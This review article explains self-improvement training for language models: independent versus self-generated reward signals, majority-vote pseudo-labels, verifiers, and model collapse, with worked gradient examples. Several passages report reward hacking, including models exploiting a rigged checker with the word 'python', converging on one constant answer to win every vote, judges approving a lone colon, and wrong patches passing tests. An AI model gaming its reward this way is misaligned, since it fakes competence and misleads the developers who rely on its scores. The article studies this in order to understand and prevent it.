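# Independent Sources of Training Signal for Self-Improving AI: Human Preferences, Self-Play with Outside Judges, and Active Data Selection

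## The self-improvement loop and what makes a signal independent

In machine learning, self-improvement means training a model on material it has produced. A language model answers a set of questions, something scores the answers, and training adjusts the model to give high-scoring answers more often. The adjusted model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. Developers use such loops to teach models mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. Expert-written training data is expensive, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may have little left to teach a model that already matches them at a task.

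Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation or correction and in which each round builds on the products of earlier rounds. The word "self" is a little misleading, because their definition allows outside components, such as a separate model that scores the answers. The score can therefore come from almost anywhere, and its source matters a good deal because the loop uses the score to separate good answers from bad ones. If the score comes from the model's own judgement, the model can end up learning its own mistakes as if they were correct.

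An independent signal is training information that nobody could compute from the model's weights and outputs alone, and whose errors are not correlated with the model's. A self-generated signal comes from the model's own answers, confidence or judgement. Independent signals can come from people who say which of two answers they prefer, from self-play with an outside judge, or from active data selection, which means choosing examples by estimating what the model would learn from them.

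### One round of training

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical exercise for a model practising school mathematics: add up all the prime numbers below 20. The right answer is 77, but a model that counts 1 as a prime will get 78.

The model being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a given problem. A rollout is one complete answer drawn from the policy, including its reasoning. Suppose the training program draws eight rollouts for the primes exercise, and two end in 77 and six in 78.

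A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, then scores the rollouts. Here the judge is a short program that picks out each rollout's final number and compares it with an answer key. A judge like this, which checks correctness against a rule, an execution result or a reference, is called a verifier. The score is the reward, which is 1 for each rollout that ends in 77 and 0 for the rest.

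Next comes the policy-gradient update, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that rewarded rollouts become more probable. In Lambert's notation, lightly simplified, the change in the weights θ after a rollout y to a problem x is

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

The gradient on the right is the direction that would make this rollout more likely. The advantage, A, sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative A reverses it. One popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, computes A by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With two right answers out of eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each 77 gets an advantage of +1.73 and each 78 gets −0.58. If all eight rollouts had been wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn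 nothing from the problem.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on what a prime number is. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, notes that the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. If the answer key listed 78 by mistake, the same update would push the model towards 78.

Many recipes add a brake. The training procedure then maximises

E[reward] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

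where the second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those it had before training, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty discourages a policy from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well. Lambert observes that many recipes for training reasoning models now switch it off, which removes one restraint on a policy that has found a flaw in its judge.

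The new model then attempts the problems again. According to Lambert, ordinary fine-tuning goes through its data once or twice, while this kind of training can go through the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. A faulty verdict can therefore affect the model many times.

### From an answer key to the model's own verdict

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version of the loop for language models in *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"). They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, about ten worked examples and asked it to reason its way to answers on a large set of questions. They kept only the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and used the improved model to generate the next batch. They started each round of fine-tuning from the original weights to avoid overfitting, so only the data carried over between rounds.

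Zelikman and colleagues show that this filter approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so wrong rollouts add nothing to the gradient and the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. To address this, they revealed the correct answer, asked the model for reasoning that leads to it, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had never seen the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, 12.5 points above a baseline fine-tuned to answer directly and about the same as a model thirty times larger.

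Apart from the questions and the worked examples, the only outside information was the answer key, which gave one choice out of five for each of 9,741 training questions and would fit into three kilobytes. The model wrote all the new reasoning. The key checked only the final answer, so a bad argument passed if it reached the right letter.

Later methods needed less outside input. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces a line from STaR to ReST-EM, which scaled up this kind of self-training, then to SPIN, in which a model trains against its previous version, and finally to Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model both writes and judges the responses. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as variations on generating and then filtering. STaR filters by the correct final answer, and Constitutional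 AI by adherence to written principles. Other methods filter by agreement among the model's own samples or by the model's own verdict, and in these two cases no outside party judges individual answers.

### Where outside information can enter

In the mathematics example, outside information can enter when answers are judged, as when a person reads two explanations of the primes exercise and picks the clearer one. Such judgments matter most when answers can be better or worse but no answer key could exist, as in Lambert's example of a request to explain opportunity cost. People cannot read every rollout, so developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer, then use it to score the rollouts.

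An independent signal can also come from the judge of a contest or of a self-made task. In self-play, the model supplies its own opponents or problems. If it invents a new exercise about a sum of primes, no textbook lists the answer, but a program that computes the sum or a proof checker could settle it. The outcome is then independent of the model, even though the model wrote the problem.

The third place an independent signal can enter is the choice of data: which problems to practise, which answers to show to people, and which examples to include in the training set. The choice matters because, as in the eight-rollout example above, a problem the policy always solves or always fails produces no update. But selection by itself is a weaker source than the other two. If a question is selected using the model's own uncertainty and a person answers it, only the answer is independent. If the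 policy also answers the question, the loop receives no outside signal.

### Three senses of independence

A signal may be independent in one sense and far from independent in another. The names used below for these senses (origin, error and resistance) are working labels, not standard terms in the field.

A signal is independent in origin if its information does not come from the model being trained. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses this distinction to divide rewards for training without labelled answers into those internal to the model and those from an external judge. Origin is the easiest property to check, because one only has to trace where the signal came from, but it also guarantees the least. An external judge reduces the model's tendency to confirm itself, according to *JURY-RL*, but may introduce its own biases into the training.

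A judge's errors are independent if they do not coincide with the model's. If the model and the judge both count 1 as a prime, the judge will approve the model's wrong answer of 78. We can test for independence by checking whether the judge approves the wrong answers the model favours more often than other wrong answers.

A language model from another company, used in place of an answer key, is independent in origin from the model it grades, but its errors are largely not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both miss a multiple-choice question. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, they did so about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the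 same company, and between more accurate models even when their developers and architectures differed. When one model graded the others using its own answers as the key, it marked the wrong answers it shared with them as correct and overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

Some of the excess over 33% probably comes from the questions, because examiners write tempting wrong options and two unrelated students would often choose the same one. Training still rewards the policy for the shared mistake, whatever its cause. The problem does not look likely to fade as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds more similar errors among more capable models, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between language models and a different kind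 of judging system.

A judge's errors do more damage when they share a direction. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that errors specific to single problems cancel out over a large enough batch, however common they are, while errors that share a direction leave a bias that no batch size removes. For example, a judge that treats 1 as a prime distorts every exercise about primes, so its errors don't cancel out the way isolated arithmetic slips do.

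Resistance means that the model cannot move the score except by doing better. Gupta and Joshi give the mathematics of the easy case. Let ρ⁺ be the rate at which a verifier passes wrong answers and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects right ones. If its errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, a wrong answer earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The policy learns from the gap between them,

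J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

and as long as J is positive, theory predicts that training still moves the right way, only more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Not every model is so sturdy. Another one, in the same study, collapsed at 30%.

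An error that the policy can trigger at will is far worse than random noise. In a second experiment from the review, the researchers rigged the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks so that a wrong answer could earn the reward by including the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an unrigged checker. The checker was independent in origin, and its errors were unrelated to the model's weaknesses in arithmetic, so it lacked only resistance to exploitation. When the researchers made the trick work only half the time, the model did not exploit it, because the trick no longer earned enough reward relative to answering without it.

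Model judges are often weak here too. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which language-model judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. Resistance is weaker still if the judge and the policy share weights. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that with a separate judge, the policy can raise its reward only by shifting towards answers the judge already rates highly. With shared weights, the same update can also make the judge more lenient. In that paper's experiment, plain training with shared weights lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by roughly 19 points over 400 steps.

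### A ranking of signals

Chen and colleagues, whose July 2026 survey covers 1,250 papers, rank the available signals by reliability. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers come first because they are sound by construction. Execution feedback from tests and compilers comes second; it is reliable, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges, which include reward models and language models acting as judges, come third because their reliability is limited by their competence. Intrinsic signals, such as the model's confidence or its agreement with itself, come last because they are the easiest to game, though they are also the easiest to obtain. Human preferences are not a separate level in this ranking, but a reward model trained on them counts as a learned judge. The less reliable signals cover a wider range of tasks, since a model can produce a confidence score for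 almost any question but few questions allow a formal proof.

Across the survey, stronger demonstrated self-improvement goes with signals nearer the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues call this "a qualitative pattern we observe throughout the corpus, not a measured law", and the caution is warranted. Their papers are a sample, most of them from 2026, and a single annotator corrected the automatic sorting. The tasks also vary with the signals. Proof checkers and test suites belong to mathematics and programming, where progress is easiest to demonstrate, so the ranking may partly reflect the subject matter. Nor does a sound signal guarantee a stable loop. Chen and colleagues cite a study of models learning to write code in which performance rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, under a reward that a program could verify.

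The ranking fits the three senses of independence fairly well. Intrinsic signals are not independent in origin. Learned judges can be, but they tend to share the model's errors and to become unreliable when the model is optimized against them. Execution feedback does better on shared errors but can still be exploited. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Proof checkers come closest to being independent in all three senses, but they depend on a correct formal statement. Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes such a statement, and someone still has to translate the exercise into it. If the translation uses a definition of "prime" that includes 1, Lean will certify the wrong answer, 78.

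## How a model's own judgement reinforces its errors

A developer with thousands of mathematics questions and no answer key can still give every rollout a reward. The model answers each question several times, a program finds the most common final answer, and rollouts that end in that answer get a reward of 1 while the others get 0. This majority-vote reward requires almost nothing beyond the rollouts already needed for training. It rests on the reasonable assumption that an answer a model reaches repeatedly is more likely to be right than one it reaches once.

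The winning answer is a pseudo-label, a label that a model supplies for an unlabelled example and then learns from as if it were true. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces such methods back to work on classifiers, including a 2013 technique that trained a classifier on its own most confident labels. With these methods, a model fits its own wrong labels, grows more confident in them, and then produces them again. Arazo and colleagues, cited in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied this weakness in 2020 under the name of confirmation bias.

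### One update by hand

Suppose the model attempts the exercise about the primes below 20 again, this time with 16 rollouts. Ten end in the wrong answer, 78, four in the right one, 77, and the last two in 75 and 60. The vote gives each 78 a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, whereas an answer key would reward only the four 77s. Under the vote, the average reward is 10/16, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. Each 78 therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77, and every other rollout, including the four correct ones, gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29.

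| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage under the vote | Advantage under an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 (wrong) | 10 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 77 (right) | 4 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 75 and 60 (wrong) | 2 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Rewarding the majority answer makes 78 more likely and penalizes each correct rollout exactly as much as each rollout with a different wrong answer. If, a few rounds later, 15 of the 16 rollouts end in 78 and one still ends in the correct answer, 77, that one gets an advantage of −3.87. The penalty on each correct rollout therefore grows as correct rollouts become rarer. Once all 16 end in 78, every advantage is zero and training no longer corrects the mistake. Even if an answer key replaced the vote at that point, there would be no correct rollout to reward.

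Sampling more rollouts doesn't help either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways in which a vote can go wrong. For a question with two possible answers, the chance U that the vote picks the wrong one is

U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

where B is 1 if the policy's favourite answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the chance that a sample of m rollouts elects something other than the favourite. They show that V is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where ρ is the policy's chance of answering correctly, so extra rollouts shrink it quickly. If the favourite is right, U shrinks too. If the favourite is wrong, U equals 1 − V and approaches certainty. With ρ = 0.3, for example, the vote is wrong at least 86% of the time with 25 rollouts and at least 99.9% of the time with 101. *Label-free steering* (2026)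 gives a similar bound for questions with many possible answers, on the condition that the right answer is already the policy's most common one.

Wang and colleagues add that the votes alone generally cannot show that the favourite answer is wrong, since a lopsided vote for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer. Their method therefore deals only with V, by making the policy learn more cautiously from split votes. It matched or beat the strongest rival method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

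### Measuring the loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, define three measures of the damage. Write r for the reward that the update uses and r* for the reward that an answer key would give. Reward noise is the average gap between them over the G rollouts:

ρ_noise = (1/G) Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ*|

In the primes exercise, the vote gives too much reward to ten of the 16 rollouts, too little to four, and the right amount to the other two. The reward is wrong for 14 of the 16, so the noise is 0.875. If the ten had given the correct answer, 77, the noise would have been zero.

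Policy-reward coupling is 1 minus the average gap between the reward r and the reward the policy would have given itself. Under a majority vote the two rewards are equal, so the coupling is 1, its maximum. An answer key would lower it to 0.125 in this exercise. High coupling is harmless when the majority is right, because the vote then agrees with the key. Tan and colleagues therefore report coupling separately for right and wrong majorities.

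The last measure is the skew between under-reward and over-reward. It is the ratio of under-rewards to over-rewards, here 4/10, minus the ratio expected if errors were equally common among right and wrong rollouts, here 4/12. A negative result means a tilt towards over-reward. The primes exercise on its own gives 0.40 − 0.33, which is slightly positive, even though ten of its fourteen errors are over-rewards. The tilt appears when the batch also contains problems that the model gets right. Pooling the exercise with another on which all 16 rollouts are correct leaves the error ratio at 0.40 but gives 20 right rollouts to 12 wrong ones, so the skew becomes 0.40 − 1.67 = −1.27. In real training runs with self-generated rewards, Tan and colleagues found that noise accumulated and the skew drifted towards over-reward.

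To separate the effects of the amount and type of reward error, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers and deliberately corrupted the true rewards. More noise slowed learning and, past a certain level, made it collapse. At the same noise level, rewards that were too high did more harm than rewards that were too low, and errors that followed the model's own predictions did more harm than those that didn't.

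They then ran ordinary majority-vote training on the same problems and corrected some of the rewards during training. Without corrections, the model reached 57.6%. Correcting a randomly chosen 10% of the over-rewards raised this to 66.6%, correcting half gave 83.1%, and correcting all gave 96.0%. Correcting all the under-rewards but none of the over-rewards gave only 74.8%.

The worked example suggests why the two kinds of repair differ so much. Resetting the ten wrongly rewarded 78s to zero, with no other change, leaves all 16 rollouts with a reward of zero, so the problem produces no update. If the rewards for the four correct 77s are raised to 1 instead, the 77s and the 78s each get an advantage of +0.38, and the model goes on learning the mistake alongside the right answer. If so, an outside judge that only vetoed problems with a wrong majority would already remove most of the harm.

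### Sharpening

Majority voting is one of many self-generated rewards. Others reward the model for confidence, for instance for low entropy, which means putting most of the probability on a few possible next words. He et al. argue from theory and experiments that all of these rewards ultimately sharpen the model's initial distribution of answers.

For the majority vote, one can see this from the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty for drifting from the starting policy, π_ref. It has a known form,

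π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β)

so a reward of 1 for the majority answer multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the proportions among all other answers alone. With β = 1, one full round of training would take the answer 78 from 62.5% to 82%. If the next round starts from the new policy, it reaches 92%, then 97%. The formula contains no reference to the truth, and it would have done the same for 77 if 77 had been ahead. Published experiments often set β to 0.001, at which point the penalty hardly restrains anything.

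Sharpening is useful when the right answer is the model's most common one but the model doesn't give it reliably. Suppose a policy gets a problem right in 7 rollouts out of 16, and its nine wrong answers are spread over four different numbers. The vote then picks the right label, and training can raise the model's accuracy on that problem from 44% to almost 100%, which helps a user who asks only once.

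In arithmetic experiments by Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave the right answer in 41.5% of attempts before training, and at least one of its 16 attempts was right on 89.2% of problems. Majority-vote training raised the first figure to 57.4% but cut the second to 60.2%. The model had become more consistent, but on a large share of the problems it no longer found a right answer that it had occasionally found before. With true rewards, the figures were 93.2% and 95.5%. The model therefore had most of the knowledge it needed within reach at the start, and majority-vote training caused it to lose much of it.

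### From early gains to collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, continued majority-vote training past the gains to see what happens next. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on each of three question sets, with 16 problems per step and 32 rollouts per problem. They tested it on competition problems outside those sets.

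At its peak, the model's accuracy on all three sets was roughly double what it was before training. On two of them, the MATH collection and past papers of the American AIME contest, it matched the peak of a model trained on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it at first kept pace with a model trained on true answers, but peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of that model's final performance. It then deteriorated sharply while the other model kept improving. The MATH run also collapsed when Shafayat and colleagues continued it beyond two passes through the data.

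Just as test accuracy fell, the model's self-assigned reward and its distance from the original model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote an essentially random string of words and then gave the same final answer to every question. This is reward hacking, because a policy that always gives the same answer wins every vote unanimously and so earns the maximum reward. Shafayat and colleagues expect training to produce this behaviour whenever it is easier to learn than the mathematics.

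In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved temporarily and then collapsed. At step 846 it was answering 0 regardless of the question, because the reward had taught it to do so even when it could still work out the correct answer. On a problem about a sucrose solution, for example, its reasoning reached the correct 68.4 grams before it gave 0 as the final answer.

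Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a policy could exploit a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. They proposed a reward that is higher when a rollout's intermediate reasoning already points to its own final answer. On the MATH benchmark, a small Llama model trained this way reached 51.2%, compared with 51.8% when trained with true answers. Such a reward would probably have penalised the sucrose rollout, but it would not penalise a model that consistently counts 1 as a prime, since every step of that reasoning leads to 78.

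A model can also grade its own answers individually. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, respond to instructions and judge its own responses. They used its judgements to pair better responses with worse ones, then trained it on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. After three rounds, the model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. It had also become a better judge, which raised the possibility that a model's writing and judgement could improve together.

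However, three rounds are few. AlpacaEval 2.0 also uses a language model to compare responses, so a high score on it is weak evidence of correctness. Self-grading has done badly in competition mathematics, where correctness is easy to check. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own judgements, its average over six benchmarks fell from 25.7% to 13.4%. Majority voting raised the same model's average to 33.0%.

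### How wrong votes can still produce good updates

In practice, many problems with a wrong majority get better, although the primes exercise alone suggests they should only get worse. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers an explanation. Each update adds up the gradients from a whole batch of problems, and all of them change the same weights. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The wrong label on the primes exercise therefore has little effect on the model's output there, which depends on the combined effect of all the labels in the batch.

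The paper compares the update that the votes produce with the one that true answers would produce:

G_vote = (1 − s) · G_true + E

Here s is the part of the true update that is missing from the vote-based update, and E is a remainder at right angles to the true direction. A positive s only shortens the step. E can move the model in the wrong direction, but only if the errors from different problems point in similar directions. If the errors are unrelated, their combined length over B problems grows like √B, while a signal common to all the problems grows like B, so the errors shrink relative to the signal.

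Measurements on five models from the Qwen and Llama families fit this account. The expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error, and the vote's errors lined up no more than those of a random reward. When the researchers deliberately flipped 20% of the true labels at random, the update's direction did not change. Flipping the same share according to response length reduced the cosine between the resulting update and the true one, which is 1 when their directions coincide, to 0.29. Flipping 31% this way reduced it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the truth.

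The model also improved on problems where its majority answer was wrong. In the first training batch of the main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority, and the vote-based update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. Among hard test problems that the model never trained on, 66 had a wrong majority at the start. After 20 steps, 13 of these had a correct majority, about three times as many as repeated sampling would produce by chance. This is evidence against the simplest sharpening account, which treats each problem in isolation and so can't explain how a wrong majority becomes correct. Training on votes for problems that the model mostly gets right seems to improve its answers to the others.

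Training with true answers still improved accuracy more than training with votes. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, and according to the paper, agreement at each step doesn't guarantee that two training runs end in the same place.

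The runs also covered only 5,120 problems (20 steps of 256), whereas the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. Shafayat and colleagues also used batches of 16 problems, which gave errors less chance to cancel out. For Qwen3-4B-Base, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* estimates that the common signal begins to dominate at about 37 to 50 problems per batch.

The two sets of results are probably compatible. Early in training, the wrong answers that win a model's majority vote are mostly unrelated mistakes, so they cancel out. A policy that has started to answer 0 to everything makes the same error on every problem, so its errors don't cancel.

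### Putting distance between the policy and its labels

Several remedies still use self-generated labels but make them depend less on the current policy. The simplest is to collect the model's votes once, before training, and keep them fixed. The model then no longer earns reward for drifting towards a constant answer, because the labels don't change as it does. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable and performed about as well as collecting fresh votes.

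Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried two subtler arrangements. In the first, a larger model rewrites each question in different words, the policy answers both forms, and the majority answer to one form becomes the label for the other. In the second, the labels come from the votes of a teacher, a copy of the policy that follows it slowly. After each step,

teacher = α · teacher + (1 − α) · policy

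with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 over the run. The teacher thus moves 1% of the way towards the policy per step at the beginning and 0.01% at the end, and a new trick earns little until the teacher has picked it up as well. A third version combines both arrangements.

The slow teacher worked better on difficult data. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO questions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model scored 64.1% after plain majority voting, 75.9% with rephrased questions and 91.9% with the slow teacher. The rephrasing version still collapsed on DAPO, probably in part because the current policy still generated its labels.

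The larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored higher on GSM8K when trained with the slow teacher (94.0%) than with true answers (87.2%). With the slow teacher, though, it scored six points lower on MATH-500, and 16.4% against 24.6% on the much harder AIME 2024 problems. The GSM8K result alone therefore overstates how well the slow teacher works.

Distancing the teacher from the model being trained can also hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues froze the teacher, the figure fell from 94.0% to 88.4%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* likewise found that labels from a frozen model delivered far less of the true update than the current policy's votes did, although they were nearly as accurate. Shafayat and colleagues saw no such loss, but they used a different model and longer runs, and nobody seems to have reconciled the findings.

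Tan and colleagues use several policies at once. By default they train two copies of the same model on different shares of the questions. Each copy contributes 8 rollouts per problem, and the pooled vote m decides the hard reward, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They blend it with a soft reward, the share p of pooled rollouts that gave the same answer:

r = (1 − α) · p + α · [answer = m]

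The weight α (unrelated to the teacher's α) rises with the ensemble's confidence. In the primes exercise, a purely soft reward would give each answer of 78 a reward of 0.625 and each answer of 77 a reward of 0.25. This would lower the noise from 0.875 to 0.59 but still favour the wrong answer, 78. A further rule adjusts how many rollouts with each answer enter the update, so that an uncertain majority counts for less. At the end, the copies merge into one model.

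Tan and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on DAPO questions and tested on six competition benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy (%) | At least one of 8 attempts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| The model's own verdicts | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Ensemble of two policies | 37.5 | 52.8 |
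| Verified answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

In relative terms, the ensemble scored 6.2% above the best rival self-rewarding method and 3.6% below training on verified answers. Its accuracy rose smoothly as the training set grew from 8,000 to 1,024,000 samples. The gap to verified answers was larger on the synthetic arithmetic problems, where the best ensemble reached 71.5% and training on verified answers reached 93.2%. After training with any of the self-rewarding methods in the table, the model could find a right answer within eight attempts on fewer problems than before.

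None of these methods brings in outside evidence about what is true. A model that counts 1 as a prime will probably do so however the question is worded, and so will its slow teacher and its sibling, because all three started from the same weights. Even separately developed models often share mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

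### What separates gain from collapse

The most important condition is that the model's initial confidence matches its correctness, so that its top answer is already right on most problems. He et al. tested a range of self-generated rewards and saw accuracy rise and then fall with all of them. The timing of the collapse depended on the model's prior knowledge and hardly at all on engineering choices. They use this timing as a diagnostic, the Model Collapse Step, which counts the training steps until a model trained on its own votes collapses. The count predicts how much the model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers. Their claim that every self-generated reward eventually fails may be too strong, given the smooth curve that Tan et al. report for their ensemble, but the evidence supports it fairly well for rewards from a single policy.

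Rahman and colleagues found the same dependence across model families. Majority voting gave lasting improvements only to models with extra mathematical pretraining, and rewarding confidence always ended in collapse. They also replaced the true answers to some questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, the same error that majority voting makes. Qwen models working on mathematics and science kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers replaced, while Llama models deteriorated at 50%.

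In mathematics at least, the Llama models lacked faithful reasoning, because they often reached correct answers through steps that didn't support them. So Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After that, majority-vote training improved the model. The same preparation failed when it used solutions that left out the reasoning. Some of the success of self-generated rewards therefore depends on outside information that the model learned earlier.

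Training on easier questions also helps. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, the model trained for three full passes without collapsing and came close to the performance it reached when trained with true answers on the whole set. They could identify the easy problems without an answer key by how lopsided the vote was. Such a filter works by changing which problems are used to compute the reward, and other filters on the training data can have a similar effect.

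Training on a very small set of questions is also fairly safe. Shafayat et al. trained a model on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 contest. For almost every problem, the model came to give the same answer on each attempt, and then it stopped changing. With so few questions, the model can settle on a separate answer to each one, and the updates die out before it has an incentive to learn a single answer for all of them. He et al. report that small sets prevent collapse even when all the initial majority answers are wrong. This stability suits a developer who wants to adapt a model to a particular batch of problems, but it limits how much the model can learn.

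The last condition is knowing when to stop training. The self-assigned reward can't show this, because it rises fastest during the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, along with their true answers, which were never used as a reward. Accuracy on these problems showed when to end the run, and performance on the other test sets was close to its best at the same step.

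## What outside information adds, and how much is needed

A theorem from information theory helps explain why Shafayat and colleagues could learn something from a few held-back answers that they could not learn from the model's own votes. More recent theoretical work estimates how much outside information a self-training loop needs, and where the loop ends up if that information is faulty.

### The limits of reprocessing

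The theorem is the data-processing inequality. Let M be a fact about the world, D the data that a model learned from, and Y anything the model produces from D. Then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the training data leave it open whether a certain bridge opened in 1911 or 1912. No essay, vote or self-criticism by the model can then settle the date, and neither can a second model that learns from those essays. Drawing more random samples doesn't help, because chance has no connection with the bridge.

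The primes exercise is different. The training data contain the definition of a prime, and 77 follows from it, so a model can move from 78 to 77 without any new fact about the world. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, distinguish the information that data contain from the information that a learner with limited time can reach. They illustrate this with a list of n entries, all zeros except for a single 1. The whole list fixes the position of the 1, but a learner who reads only the first b entries gains on average

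log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

bits. With eight entries, reading four of them yields 2 of the 3 available bits. Reading on raises the figure to 3, although the list hasn't changed.

They also tested this on 48 hidden rules that generate sequences of zeros and ones. Each learner saw only the first 16 digits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. One program searched for rules that fitted the digits it saw and averaged their predictions. At its largest search budget, it was 74.8% accurate, while a small neural network trained on the same digits was 54.4% accurate, little better than guessing. The program had an advantage, because its list of possible rules included the true one. But its accuracy rose as it searched further, even though it saw no new digits. Majority voting probably helps at first for a similar reason, because it uses computation to bring out information the model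 already has.

Imitation alone doesn't push a model in that direction. If a new model R trains on samples from an old model Q, its average loss is

H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R)

The first term, the entropy of Q, is fixed. The second measures how much R differs from Q and is smallest when the two are identical. A perfect student therefore reproduces its teacher, including its mistakes, so any improvement has to come from something the loop adds to imitation, such as a filter or a reward.

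Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much a good filter could add. They trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, five numbers that characterise each matrix. Its single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was within 1% for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%. An outside judge that picked the best candidate could therefore triple the model's accuracy while supplying at most 5.6 bits of information per problem, enough to identify one candidate among 50.

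### Model collapse and the value of old data

A model trained to imitate its own output should in theory stay the same, but it usually gets worse because it learns from a finite sample. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse. Over successive generations, the model first loses rare material and then gets worse overall. In one of their experiments, published in 2024, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about church architecture by writing about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

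Zenil and colleagues work out the simplest case exactly. Let V be the chance that two random outputs of a model differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs from the one before, then on average

V(next) = (1 − 1/N) · V(now)

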